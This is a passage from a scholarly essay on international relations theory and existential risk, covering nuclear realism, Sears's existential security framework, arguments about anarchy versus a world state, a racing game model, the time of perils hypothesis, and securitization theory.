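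The nuclear realists' case against victory has held up better than their forecast. According to van Munster and Sylvest, they believed that a world of nuclear-armed states was bound to produce a suicidal war between great powers. About seventy years later, such states still exist and the war has not happened, so the forecast was too strong, at least on that timescale. In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz retracted some of his earlier ideas about the nation-state. Concern for the whole species also does not guarantee caution. In the late 1940s, Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic bombs to threaten the Soviet Union into submission.

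Morgenthau came to share much of this outlook. In his essay "Death in the Nuclear Age" (*Commentary*, September 1961), he asked what nuclear war would do to the meaning of death. *From Here to Eternity* (2018), a post on Arms Control Wonk by the arms control expert Michael Krepon, reprints the central passages. Morgenthau argued that people give their lives and deaths meaning by making themselves and their works remembered. In the *Iliad*, Hector dies and his father Priam mourns him. If Hector, Priam and everyone else who could remember Hector had died at the same moment, his death would have meant nothing. Morgenthau also thought that a sacrifice has meaning only if an identifiable person chooses it, which nobody does in a mass slaughter.

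The essay matters to IR because states have always asked people to die for them. If Morgenthau is right, dying for one's country makes sense only if someone will be left to remember, so it depends on the survival of a wider human community. He complained that people still treated nuclear war as a larger version of past wars. *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* (1964) describes the same gap between the nuclear age and older institutions and habits of thought.

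Morgenthau may have overstated how much memory matters. Someone who dies pulling a child from a fire has done something worthwhile even if nobody finds out. His argument also applies in full only to extinction. A war that killed 5 billion people would leave some 3 billion to remember them. Morgenthau would then have to rely on his point about choice, which applies just as well to the bombing of Dresden.

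### Sears's argument from destructive power

Sears turned these concerns into a theory of IR. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* applies historical security materialism, an approach associated with the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Its central idea is that the means of destruction people possess determine which political arrangements can keep them safe. Sears follows a Marxist pattern, in which the forces of production outgrow the institutions around them, but replaces production with destruction. The theory has four parts:

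- *Forces of destruction* are the material capacities to kill and destroy, which now include anthropogenic existential threats.
- *Modes of protection* are the practices people use to stay safe, such as war, the use of military force and the balance of power.
- *Political units and structure* are nation-states and the anarchy in which they live.
- *Security ideologies* are beliefs about how to be safe, such as the primacy of national security and the doctrines of self-help and power politics.

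The argument then has five steps:

1. The forces of destruction determine which modes of protection, political units and ideologies can provide security.
2. The forces of destruction now include several that could end civilisation or the species.
3. War, military force and the balance of power cannot protect people from these.
4. Nation-states, anarchy and the ideology of national security depend on those modes of protection, so a growing contradiction separates them from the forces of destruction.
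5. Humanity is interdependent for its survival, because no state can protect its own people from these threats while others remain exposed.

Therefore, Sears concludes, security is better understood as the survival of humanity.

The history of artillery illustrates the first step. A baron in a castle could defy a king until cannon could knock down the walls. After that, protection required larger armies and more expensive fortresses. Small lordships could not afford them and were absorbed by bigger states.

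The other steps apply most clearly to nuclear weapons. If Russia launched its nuclear missiles at the United States, even the strongest army in the world could not stop them. A larger American arsenal could not stop them either, since extra warheads would increase the damage in Russia without reducing the damage in the United States. An American first strike might destroy many Russian missiles on the ground, but some of those on submarines would survive.

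Deterrence is harder to fit into the argument. A single state can adopt it under anarchy without caring about other states' citizens, and it may have prevented a third world war. Sears can answer that, unlike older modes of protection, deterrence leaves the population undefended. Americans are safe only as long as Russian leaders choose not to fire, which is already a kind of interdependence.

Nuclear weapons make survival interdependent in two ways. First, two states that deter each other hold each other's people hostage, which would be true even if smoke had no effect on the climate. Second, a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. If the soot models are right, an American attack on Russia could ruin American harvests even if Russia never fired back, and people in Brazil could starve because of a war in which their government had no part. This wider interdependence puts the survival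 of humanity at issue, rather than that of two rivals, but it depends on disputed soot estimates.

Marx expected a rising class to resolve the contradiction he described through revolution. It is hard to see who could play that role here, since the governments best placed to change the system are the ones that hold the weapons. Sears's dissertation is about why they so often fail to act. His theory supports the conclusion that existing arrangements cannot make people secure, but it does not show that those arrangements will be replaced.

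### Three frameworks for security

A year earlier, Sears had described what security policy would look like if its referent object, the thing to keep secure, were humanity. Sears called this existential security and contrasted it with two established frameworks. National security is the concern of defence ministries. Human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, concerns the safety of individual people, including from their own governments. The last column of the table gives Sears's proposal, and the other two give common usage.

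| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individuals and communities | Humankind |
| Core value | Sovereignty and territorial integrity | Freedom from fear and want | The survival of humanity |
| Main dangers | Attack or coercion by other states | Violence, hunger, disease, repression | Anthropogenic existential threats |
| Means | Armed forces, alliances, deterrence | Development, aid, protection of civilians | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience |
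| Actors | National governments | Governments, international bodies, aid organisations | Nation-states and global political institutions |
| Time horizon | Years to decades | The present and near future | Across generations |

The rivalry between India and Pakistan shows how the frameworks differ. An Indian official concerned with national security might want more warheads to deter an attack. Someone concerned with human security might start with the villagers who live under shelling in Kashmir. Under Sears's framework, the priorities would be mutual restraint, through limits on both arsenals, and resilience, through food reserves around the world in case those limits failed. Sears thought treating existential threats as national security issues could even make them worse, since the Indian official's extra warheads would add to the soot from any war.

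Existential security is clearly different from national security, but less clearly different from human security, since if every living person were safe from nuclear war, humanity would be too. Sears's framework differs from human security mainly in giving weight to future generations and in protecting humanity as a whole rather than each person. The second difference could be dangerous, because a policy that sacrificed a million people to reduce the risk of extinction might count as a gain for existential security, even though it would plainly violate the human security of those who died.

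Sears held that the logic of security, which is to protect something from threats to its survival, is the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry doubt that this logic extends so easily from states to the planet.

### Redefining the great powers

In a later paper, Sears also proposed defining a great power as a state whose national capabilities pose an existential threat to humanity. IR scholars usually rank states by military and economic strength, and they call the system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one, two or more great powers. Sears assessed eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) on nuclear war, climate change and AI. He found that China, Russia and the United States met his definition, and concluded that the system is multipolar.

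Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, lists the same three great powers, although his subject is ordinary security competition. This agreement lends Sears's measure some plausibility, but the list is in dispute. Lind (2024) cites several scholars who deny that the world is multipolar, including Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who call multipolarity a myth. Russia's place on the list is doubtful by conventional measures because its economy is much smaller than those of the other two, but its nuclear arsenal makes it one of the strongest candidates by Sears's measure.

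One problem with the measure is that the number of great powers would depend on unsettled science. France has roughly 290 warheads, many of about 100 kilotons, which is enough to match the high estimate for a war between India and Pakistan. If a war on that scale would cause civilisation to collapse, France is a great power. If very little soot would reach the upper atmosphere, the case for counting even China as a great power becomes weaker. Another problem is that the test was limited to eight leading states, so it could not have identified Pakistan, Israel or North Korea as great powers, although they have nuclear weapons too.

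Climate change fits the definition badly. China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, more than any other country, but no government can use its emissions to coerce a rival as it can with missiles. A great power is normally a state that can get its way, and the ability to destroy everyone, including oneself, is of little use for most purposes. AI is hard to fit for a different reason, because private companies build most of the leading systems and it is unclear when their capabilities count as national. If governments took the definition seriously, it could also give them a reason to avoid disarming or even to build a doomsday device, since their rank would depend on the ability to destroy everyone.

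The idea works better as a way to assign responsibility than as a measure of power. Sears himself wrote of the great powers' "differential responsibility". If three states create most of the danger, a treaty among those three matters more than one that a hundred others sign. *Nathan Sears*, an obituary in *Global Policy*, describes later research on who owns the means of destruction and in whose interest they create the risk. This approach fits engineered pandemics less well, because creating one does not require a state.

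### What a realist can reply

The fact that people can destroy humanity does not by itself establish Sears's main conclusion, that security should mean the security of humanity. A realist can accept this fact and reply that France cannot survive if humanity goes extinct, so even a French government concerned only with national security has good reason to prevent extinction.

Waltz argues more generally in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that changes in weaponry do not reduce realism's power to explain what states do. In his view, only a change of the system itself, such as the end of anarchy, would require new thinking. He finds no sign that states have begun to put international concerns ahead of national interests.

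Some writers on existential dangers also prefer to widen national security rather than replace it. In an article summarised by the Planetary Security Initiative (2026), Katherine Snow argues that adding environmental protection to national security is the most realistic option within existing state structures. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), uses Sears's framework but also holds that a state that ignores existential security undermines its national security.

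A simple calculation shows how much spending the realist reply can justify. A programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would save an expected 820,000 lives, including about 34,000 Americans and 530 New Zealanders. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly 13 million dollars, so the United States could justify spending more than 400 billion dollars on the programme for the sake of Americans alone. Shulman and Thornley rely on this kind of reasoning. But it leaves out the 96 per cent of the benefit that goes to people in other countries, and it would justify only about 7 billion dollars of spending by New Zealand. States that count only their own citizens will do something about existential risk but too little, and each will hope that others pay, a problem that IR scholars already have theories about.

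The reply is weaker when a state can reduce its own danger by increasing everyone's. In a hypothetical case, a state with 1 per cent of the world's people keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which lowers its chance of conquest this century by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of human extinction by half a point. If survival means sovereignty, as Waltz assumes, conquest and extinction are the same loss to the state, so the policy makes it safer. If survival means the lives of citizens, as Morgenthau thought, the policy makes them less safe unless a conqueror would kill more than half of them. For humanity as a whole, the policy adds 50 times as many expected deaths as it prevents, even if a conqueror would kill everyone in the state.

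So the realist reply succeeds for Morgenthau's idea of survival in many cases but fails for Waltz's in the most important ones. To conclude that governments should aim at humanity's survival, Sears still needs the moral premise that people in other countries matter, which many people would grant. But this premise doesn't refute Waltz's account of how states behave, because a state may keep guarding its sovereignty even when that endangers everyone else. Sears has a good case for revising the goal of security policy and a weaker one for revising structural realism as an explanation.

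### Considine's objection to survival itself

Sears and the realists disagree about whose survival should come first, but both assume that survival is an obvious and neutral goal. Considine objects to that assumption. Defenders of nuclear deterrence share it, because they think nuclear weapons keep everyone alive, and so do abolitionists, because they think the weapons will kill everyone.

Considine begins with what nuclear states do in the name of survival. The United States and France say they might use nuclear weapons to defend "vital interests", and Russia says the same about its sovereignty and territorial integrity. International law leaves room for this. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's very survival were at stake. Even the treaty that bans nuclear weapons lets members withdraw if extraordinary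 events jeopardise their supreme interests. Survival has become the goal that can justify anything, including a war that might leave no survivors. Since the 1950s, nuclear states have secured their survival by threatening annihilation, and Considine argues that survival and annihilation can no longer be separate ideas.

The next step in the argument is that nobody can say what survival would then consist of. Bernard Brodie, an early American strategist, thought that a total nuclear war would destroy even the values one might fight it for. Others tried to define success anyway. Glenn Snyder defined the winner as the side that came out with a better power position relative to its opponent, and Kahn hoped for "a reasonable facsimile" of the prewar standard of living. Considine thinks that strategists have made no progress since, and that the dispute between deterrence and disarmament also remains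 unresolved, because neither side questions the goal.

Considine also asks whose survival counts. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. But a nuclear war between them would also have harmed everyone else. For communities near nuclear test sites and uranium mines, part of the catastrophe has already happened. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States tested weapons in the Pacific with a combined force equal to an average of 1.6 Hiroshima bombs a day. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, yet most people still say that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki.

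Considine argues that replacing the state with humanity does not solve the problem, because it suggests that everyone faces the same danger and has suffered the same harm. She also argues that strategists, in a sense, put the weapons first. Carol Cohn, who studied American nuclear strategists in the 1980s, noticed that they used "survivability" to mean a property of missiles. Strategists such as Brodie said that the point was to protect people, but they planned for enormous numbers of deaths as long as enough weapons survived to strike back.

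Considine agrees with those who find survival through annihilation untenable, but is not satisfied with their proposals for escaping it. She offers no replacement goal and asks scholars to examine how the idea of survival functions in nuclear politics before they base arguments on it.

Strong evidence from doctrine and law shows that "survival" often means the survival of a state on its own terms, and that governments use the word to claim a right to endanger everyone. The missile example shows the same gap between protecting sovereignty and protecting lives. The tests are a fair reason to distrust anyone who treats nuclear harm as entirely hypothetical.

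The claim that survival and annihilation have become inseparable is less convincing. Threatening a disaster to prevent it is dangerous but not contradictory, and the danger depends on how likely the threat is to fail. Not all states rely on such threats. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and although their allies rely on those weapons, countries such as Ireland and Brazil do not threaten to annihilate anyone. They are still exposed to annihilation, so they have a reason to want the threats to stop.

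Disagreement about what makes survival worthwhile does not show that extinction would be acceptable. Bill McSweeney, a security scholar whom Considine cites, grants that physical survival comes first in one sense, since people have to be alive to do anything else. He calls this sense uninteresting because it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with their life. But the priority of physical survival in this sense is enough to support much of Sears's case. Extinction would also end the communities that live with the damage from nuclear tests, along with any chance of repairing it.

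Considine's objection is more serious if survival is treated as a goal that overrides all others. Governments have abused that idea, and they could do so again in the name of humanity. Survival can instead be treated as a limit on what anyone may do. A rule that no state may risk everyone's lives to save its own sovereignty would not require agreement on what survival is for. But the rule would deprive a state facing conquest of its last resort, and under anarchy no authority could enforce it.

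## Whether anarchy between states is compatible with human survival

Under anarchy, no authority can stop a nuclear-armed state from starting a war that ends civilisation. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), argues that such a war will come sooner or later unless the system changes. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Under anarchy, war between major powers is always possible.
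2. Some of those powers have thermonuclear weapons, and nobody can disinvent them.
3. A war that ends civilisation is therefore possible in any year.
4. Something that is possible every year will eventually happen.

The fourth step does not follow, because it assumes, like Russell's comparison with chicken, that the risk stays much the same from year to year. If the chance of such a war were 10 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the chance that it would ever happen would be only about 19 per cent, even though it remained possible for ever.

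Constructivists can point to Britain and France as evidence that the risk of war between states can fall. Craig replies that people who have stopped thinking of war as normal can start again. That is true, but the size of the remaining risk matters a great deal. If war had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction each year, humanity could expect to last about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species.

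Sears gives a reason to expect the risk to grow instead. In his "anarchy-technology dilemma", a civilisation learns how to destroy itself before it builds the political structures that could prevent this. Besides nuclear weapons, *Scientific Progress vs. Power Politics* (Sears, 2019) discusses gene editing, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and superintelligent AI. Anarchy makes the problem worse because states that fear one another pay for much of the research. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, adds that new weapons keep making hard-won arms control agreements obsolete.

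Sears offered the dilemma as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of intelligent life elsewhere if it is as probable as many people think. On this account, other civilisations may have destroyed themselves. The lack of signs is poor evidence for this, since life may be rare or too far away to detect. Self-destruction would also have to be nearly universal, because a single surviving civilisation could spread widely. Even if this explanation fails, the dilemma could still hold on Earth, depending on whether dangerous technology develops faster than restraint. Technology sometimes helps restraint. Satellites, for example, let the superpowers count each other's missile silos, which made arms treaties much easier to verify.

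### A race between two states

A hypothetical example shows when anarchy leads to disaster. Two states, A and B, can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. A state that races alone gains power worth 10 units to it, and its rival loses 10. If both race, the gains cancel out. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses L units. The chance is 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do.

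| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Both get 0 | A gets −10 − 0.05L; B gets 10 − 0.05L |
| A races | A gets 10 − 0.05L; B gets −10 − 0.05L | Both get −0.10L |

If B holds back, A gets 10 − 0.05L by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −0.10L by racing and −10 − 0.05L by holding back. In both cases, A does better by racing when L is below 200. The same is true for B, so neither state needs to guess what the other will do.

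When L is below 200, both states race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. With L at 100, for example, each expects to lose 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the case that people who blame anarchy usually have in mind. When L is above 200, both hold back without any treaty, inspectors or trust, although there is still no authority above them.

Suppose instead that the risk when both states race is only 6 per cent. The earlier figure of 10 per cent would fit two laboratories that could each leak a virus, while 6 per cent would fit a technology whose danger comes mainly from the first state to build it, with a second builder adding little. If B holds back, the threshold is still 200. If B races, A gets −0.06L by racing and −10 − 0.05L by holding back, so A does better by racing as long as L is below 1,000. Between 200 and 1,000, each state wants to do whatever the other does.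 With L at 400, A will hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will race is below 62.5 per cent. Two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to race.

Beliefs about the danger matter as well as trust. Let L be 500, and suppose A's government thinks each racer adds only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A will race whatever B does, because 1 per cent of 500 is only 5. B's government believes the figures of 5 and 6 per cent and would much prefer that nobody raced. But once B expects A to race, it expects to lose 30 by racing and 35 by holding back, so it races too. If B is right about the risk, A's mistake has led B to join a race it wanted to avoid.

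L also depends on what a government values. A government that thinks extinction is only twice as bad as falling behind has an L of 20, and it will race unless racing adds more than 50 percentage points to the risk. A government that puts sovereignty far above lives might well reason like this. Since L covers only the two sides' own losses, they may race at a risk that every other country would reject.

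Published models differ mainly in what the players know. In 1978 Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt, which has the same structure as the 6 per cent case, to the security dilemma. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but one who expects the others to desert does better to chase a hare. Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that give up safety for speed to build advanced AI first. More teams, more hostility between them and, surprisingly, more information about one another's capabilities can all increase the danger. This is consistent with the stag hunt, where restraint becomes safer when a player learns that a rival intends to hold back. Learning that a rival is close behind makes it more tempting to cut corners.

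### Nuclear weapons as a cause of peace

Waltz thought that nuclear weapons had made anarchy safer. As Diskaya recounts in *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* (E-International Relations), he held that second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, discourage states from starting any war that might turn nuclear. Optimistic leaders may gamble on a conventional war they are unsure of winning, but a nuclear war they might not survive frightens even them. Waltz concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons would be good for peace. Diskaya points out that this seems hard to reconcile with Waltz's 1959 view that war would always accompany separate sovereign states.

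The peace since 1945 is some evidence for Waltz. The two world wars began 25 years apart. If great-power wars had kept coming at that rate, the chance of none in the following eighty years would have been about 4 per cent, so something probably changed. (The nineteenth century was calmer, which weakens the inference.)

Nuclear weapons save lives on balance only if they make great-power wars rare enough to offset the higher death toll. The world wars killed an average of roughly 50 million people each, and a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia might kill 5 billion. If every great-power war became a full exchange, such wars would have to be a hundred times rarer than before, or one every 2,500 years, to keep expected deaths the same. If only one in ten did, great-power wars would have to be about ten times rarer, or one every 250 years. Eighty years of peace would be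 unsurprising at either rate, so we cannot tell from the record whether nuclear weapons have saved lives on balance.

Fear may also fail to keep a war limited once it has begun. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange between the United States and China, with hundreds of millions of casualties. The players faced no real danger, so this rate does not predict how often a real war would escalate that far.

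Even if Waltz was right about war, his argument does not cover every danger. Deudney notes that nuclear material could reach cults, criminal gangs or revolutionary movements, which may have no territory to retaliate against. Deterrence also cannot prevent a laboratory accident. So nuclear weapons might make great-power war less likely while the anarchy-technology dilemma gets worse in other areas.

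### A world state or mutual restraint

Craig thinks that only a world state can permanently remove the nuclear danger. It would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and prevent anyone from building more, since a great power that kept its own could defy any law it disliked. Craig's main evidence is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs until a full system of inspection was in place, and the Security Council could have punished violators without a veto. Stalin, who already had an atomic programme, expected Americans to run the system and would not accept it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were also distrustful, and thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough.

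Craig concludes that no arrangement short of a world state could make governments confident enough to disarm. But the same evidence counts against a world state. If Stalin would not let an American-led agency inspect his factories, he would hardly have let an American-led government take his weapons. Craig answers that the great powers must compromise over who controls the new state before a nuclear war. He does not say what terms they could accept. Anyone who finds a 99 per cent guarantee too weak would also have to worry that a province of the world state might hide a bomb.

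Deudney agrees that anarchy and nuclear weapons cannot safely coexist but rejects a world state, partly because it could kill its own citizens with nobody left to stop it. He proposes a confederal union in which states bind one another and no one, including the union, has nuclear weapons ready for use. Realists often compare states to billiard balls, but Deudney says nuclear weapons have made them as fragile as eggs, so they need to be kept from striking one another rather than merged into a larger state.

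The central measure is control of plutonium and enriched uranium, without which nobody can make a bomb. The world's entire stock would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and its radiation makes it detectable. States would dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the means to rebuild them, in hardened sites that other members could monitor. This would lengthen the time between deciding to use nuclear weapons and being able to use them. More than one authority would have to approve their use, laboratories would open their work to foreign scientists, and leaders who broke the rules would face criminal charges. Deudney also suggests that the members might occasionally detonate a bomb somewhere remote, with the responsible officials sitting as close as safety allows.

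Craig objects that someone has to run the union. Deudney has elsewhere called for the worldwide triumph of liberal democracy under American leadership, and Craig expects Russia and China to see the union as American rule under another name. He also doubts that the union could stay decentralised, because it would need a good deal of power to catch a state that secretly rearmed.

The second objection has a partial answer. If every member could rebuild its weapons from protected sites, a state that hid a few bombs could not disarm the others and would still face retaliation within weeks or months. The design therefore tolerates some cheating, unlike the Baruch Plan. But in a crisis each state would have a reason to start rebuilding before its rivals, which could start a very fast arms race. Craig's first objection is harder to answer, though it applies to any kind of inspection, and the United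 States and the Soviet Union did eventually accept inspectors from each other.

### Whether a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that anarchy will end whether or not anyone intends it to. In his account, the main cause is the desire for recognition, which means acceptance by others as someone with rights and equal standing. Both individuals and groups want it badly enough to risk their lives for it. The fear that anarchy creates also leads states to build more destructive weapons, so fighting for recognition does more and more damage. Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem in the one before.

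| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | The losers rebel, or equals wear each other out |
| Society of states | As sovereign rivals that may fight limited wars | Wars grow costlier, and citizens object to dying in them |
| World society | As neighbours that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help a victim of aggression |
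| Collective security | As friends that defend one another | Any state can withdraw and rearm |
| World state | As parts of one state that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects it to be stable |

The world state could leave most matters to local governments and even let them keep their armies, as long as a common authority controlled the use of force. Wendt guesses that it will arrive in 100 to 200 years, though the argument does not depend on the date.

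As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today. At the same average rate, going from 200 states to one would take about another 2,000 years. Wendt acknowledges that much of the past consolidation came through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century, as empires broke up. He counts this as support, since colonised peoples were fighting for recognition, but his theory is difficult to test if both mergers and break-ups confirm it.

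The step from unequal recognition to equality is also doubtful. Wendt follows the philosopher Hegel in arguing that a slave's recognition cannot satisfy a master, because only an equal's respect is worth having. But many masters seem to have been satisfied with their slaves' recognition. Great powers have the least to gain from equality, and Wendt expects them to accept it only as small states and groups such as al-Qaeda acquire weapons that can threaten them. Even if the result were a safer world, reaching it this way would be extremely dangerous.

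Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, arguing that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. Wendt does let people choose the route, and he concedes in a note that a plague, an asteroid or ecological collapse could prevent a world state altogether. That concession matters more to the question of human survival than to his own argument. It means a world state is inevitable only if nothing destroys the system of states first, so even if Wendt is right, humanity still has to survive anarchy until one forms.

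### The time of perils

Jebari and Adler connect these theories to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is much higher now than in the past, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. The predicted fall matters to longtermists because preventing extinction this century protects an enormous future only if humanity does not go extinct soon afterwards. If the risk of existential catastrophe were one in six every century, as Ord estimates it is for this one, humanity would have only about a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years.

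The philosopher David Thorstad complained that believers in the hypothesis had hardly argued for the fall in risk. Jebari and Adler's argument for it comes to this:

1. If humanity survives, a world system of governance will probably emerge.
2. It will probably emerge within a few centuries.
3. It will greatly reduce extinction risk.
4. It will last.

In this argument, a "world system of governance" means global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Wendt's world state, Deudney's union, and something like a worldwide European Union would all qualify.

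None of the three schools gives the first premise much support, though it seems strong because realists, constructivists and liberals seldom agree. Among realists, Jebari and Adler cite James Burnham, who wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to a world empire or to the destruction of civilisation, which is not a prediction of safety. They also cite Deudney, but Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that Deudney thinks states may well choose to keep living with anarchy. According to Wendt, realists have called a world state necessary for peace but never inevitable. Waltz and Mearsheimer did not expect one.

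Wendt makes the constructivist case, though Shannon thinks it goes against constructivism. Liberals expect trade, democracy and international institutions to reinforce one another. Robert Keohane, for example, argues that states keep institutions going because they are hard to build but easy to maintain. Yet Wendt points out that liberal forecasts of progress depend on trade deepening, democracy spreading and institutions surviving. Francis Fukuyama, whom Jebari and Adler also count as a liberal, imagines history ending in a world of sovereign states.

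Even if the three rival theories agreed on a conclusion, their agreement would not make it more likely than each theory alone does. Suppose each theory has a one-in-three chance of being right and, if right, makes a world system of governance 60 per cent likely. The overall chance is then 60 per cent, the same as if there were only one theory.

For the second premise, Jebari and Adler cite the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. They acknowledge that extrapolating from these trends assumes liberals are right about the effects of trade and institutions. But the arms control treaties that ended the Cold War have, according to Deudney, steadily unravelled since about 2000, and those treaties have more to do with extinction than the volume of trade does.

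The third premise is partly true by definition, because Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance by its good effects. But the institutions that each theory predicts may not have those effects. Deudney's union would restrain weapons but might do little about climate change, and a trading union might harmonise product standards without removing any missiles.

Thorstad doubted that political unity would help much. A world government would care about all of humanity, but the United States already cares about 4 per cent of it and China about 17 per cent, so a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be at most about 20 times that of the United States. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would also remove the rivalry that causes much of the danger. The race example supports their reply. Thorstad considers how unity would raise L, but Jebari and Adler's point is that it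 would also shrink the prize for winning. If no state gained anything by getting ahead, racing would be a bad choice at any L above zero. Greater trust could help with natural dangers too. Carl Sagan warned that in a divided world, a system for deflecting asteroids could increase the risk, presumably because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards Earth.

It is unclear how far a world system of governance would reduce the risk. If it cut the risk tenfold, from one in six per century to one in sixty, humanity would have an 85 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years but only a 19 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. Jebari and Adler accept that their argument may not support a future of a billion years. They say that such a system would make humanity more likely to survive the coming centuries and perhaps millennia, which is a much weaker claim than the one longtermists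 need.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the type of institution. Wendt's world state could prevent secession by force, while Deudney's union would let its members leave. If the union broke up after three centuries, people would still know how to build the weapons, and the dangers would return.

### Tyranny, the road to unity, and cooperation without it

A permanent world government could become a permanent tyranny. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains that Immanuel Kant stopped short of recommending a world government for this reason. Today, other states can overthrow a tyrant, or at least take in the people who flee, but under a world tyranny there would be no other states. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, but Jebari and Adler measure only extinction risk, so their argument leaves this possibility out.

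One reply, which Craig takes from Deudney, is that a world government would have no foreign enemies. It therefore could not use outside threats, as rulers often do, to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent. But tyrants have also benefited from domestic enemies, and a government whose main job was to find hidden bombs would always have an excuse to search everyone's house. Deudney himself warns that measures against nuclear terrorism erode individual rights.

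Wendt replies that an unequal world state would provoke resistance until it either collapsed or granted equality. He adds that anarchy is already despotic towards outsiders, since nobody could hold the United States to account for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The comparison is fair, but resistance might not succeed, since empires have lasted for centuries and rebels against a world state would have no foreign ally. Deudney's right to withdraw is a better safeguard against permanent tyranny, but it also makes a return to anarchy more likely, which weakens the permanence that the time of perils hypothesis requires.

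Trying to unite the world could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Burnham wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. No state has a monopoly now, but Craig thinks the most logical way to create an American-led order would be for the United States to become able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, then tell them to join or be defeated. He considers this enormously dangerous. A rival that saw the United States developing this ability might well attack before the United States had it.

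Supporters of unity answer that states can unite without conquest. The members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty gradually and peacefully, within living memory of a war that had killed tens of millions of their people. Deudney's approach would likewise proceed through successive arms agreements, without requiring any state to surrender. This is a good reply for Deudney but a weaker one for Craig, whose world state must at some point take possession of every weapon. Even the European Union has never taken over its members' armies, and it could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

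A world government may be unnecessary if gradual agreements can do so much. States have banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and nuclear weapons in orbit, on the seabed and in Antarctica. Several countries have given up nuclear weapons or programmes, and many more could build a bomb but have chosen not to. At the end of the Cold War, the superpowers made deep cuts to their arsenals with no authority above them.

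Deudney credits those cuts partly to one-world ideas. Soviet theorists under Mikhail Gorbachev revised Marxism so that history advanced the interests of humanity as a whole rather than those of the working class. They argued that new weapons had transformed the material forces of the age and that political institutions had to change in response, which is close to the theory Sears later put forward. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1940s, was a willing partner. In the race example, this corresponds to both governments coming to see L as very large and to believe the other side did too.

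Craig and Wendt reply that such cooperation lasts only while every great power wants it to, and the later unravelling of the treaties supports their view. But a world state would also depend on continued consent in practice. Large states have civil wars, and rebels sometimes capture the army's weapons. If the possibility of a catastrophic war makes anarchy intolerable, it makes a world state intolerable too. The choice between them has to rest on which is less likely to end in such a war, and nobody yet has a good estimate for either.

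## Why states fail to act on threats to humanity

States failed to agree on control of atomic energy in 1946 but agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. The international system was anarchic in both years, so anarchy alone cannot explain the difference. Sears looked for the explanation in how governments talk about a danger, especially whom they say it threatens. His dissertation draws on securitization theory, which IR scholars developed to explain why some problems are treated as security matters while others, often just as deadly, are not.

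### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Waever and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as a speech act, meaning that saying the words does something. E-International Relations quotes their comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Securitization, in their account, goes like this:

1. A speaker with some authority, such as a president or a panel of scientists, makes a claim about security.
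2. The speaker names something that must survive, the referent object. This is usually the state.
3. The speaker presents a danger as an urgent threat to its existence.
4. The speaker calls for exceptional measures, which normal politics would not allow.
5. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. It might be the public, a parliament or a handful of generals.

Until the audience accepts it, the claim is only a securitizing move, and many such moves fail.

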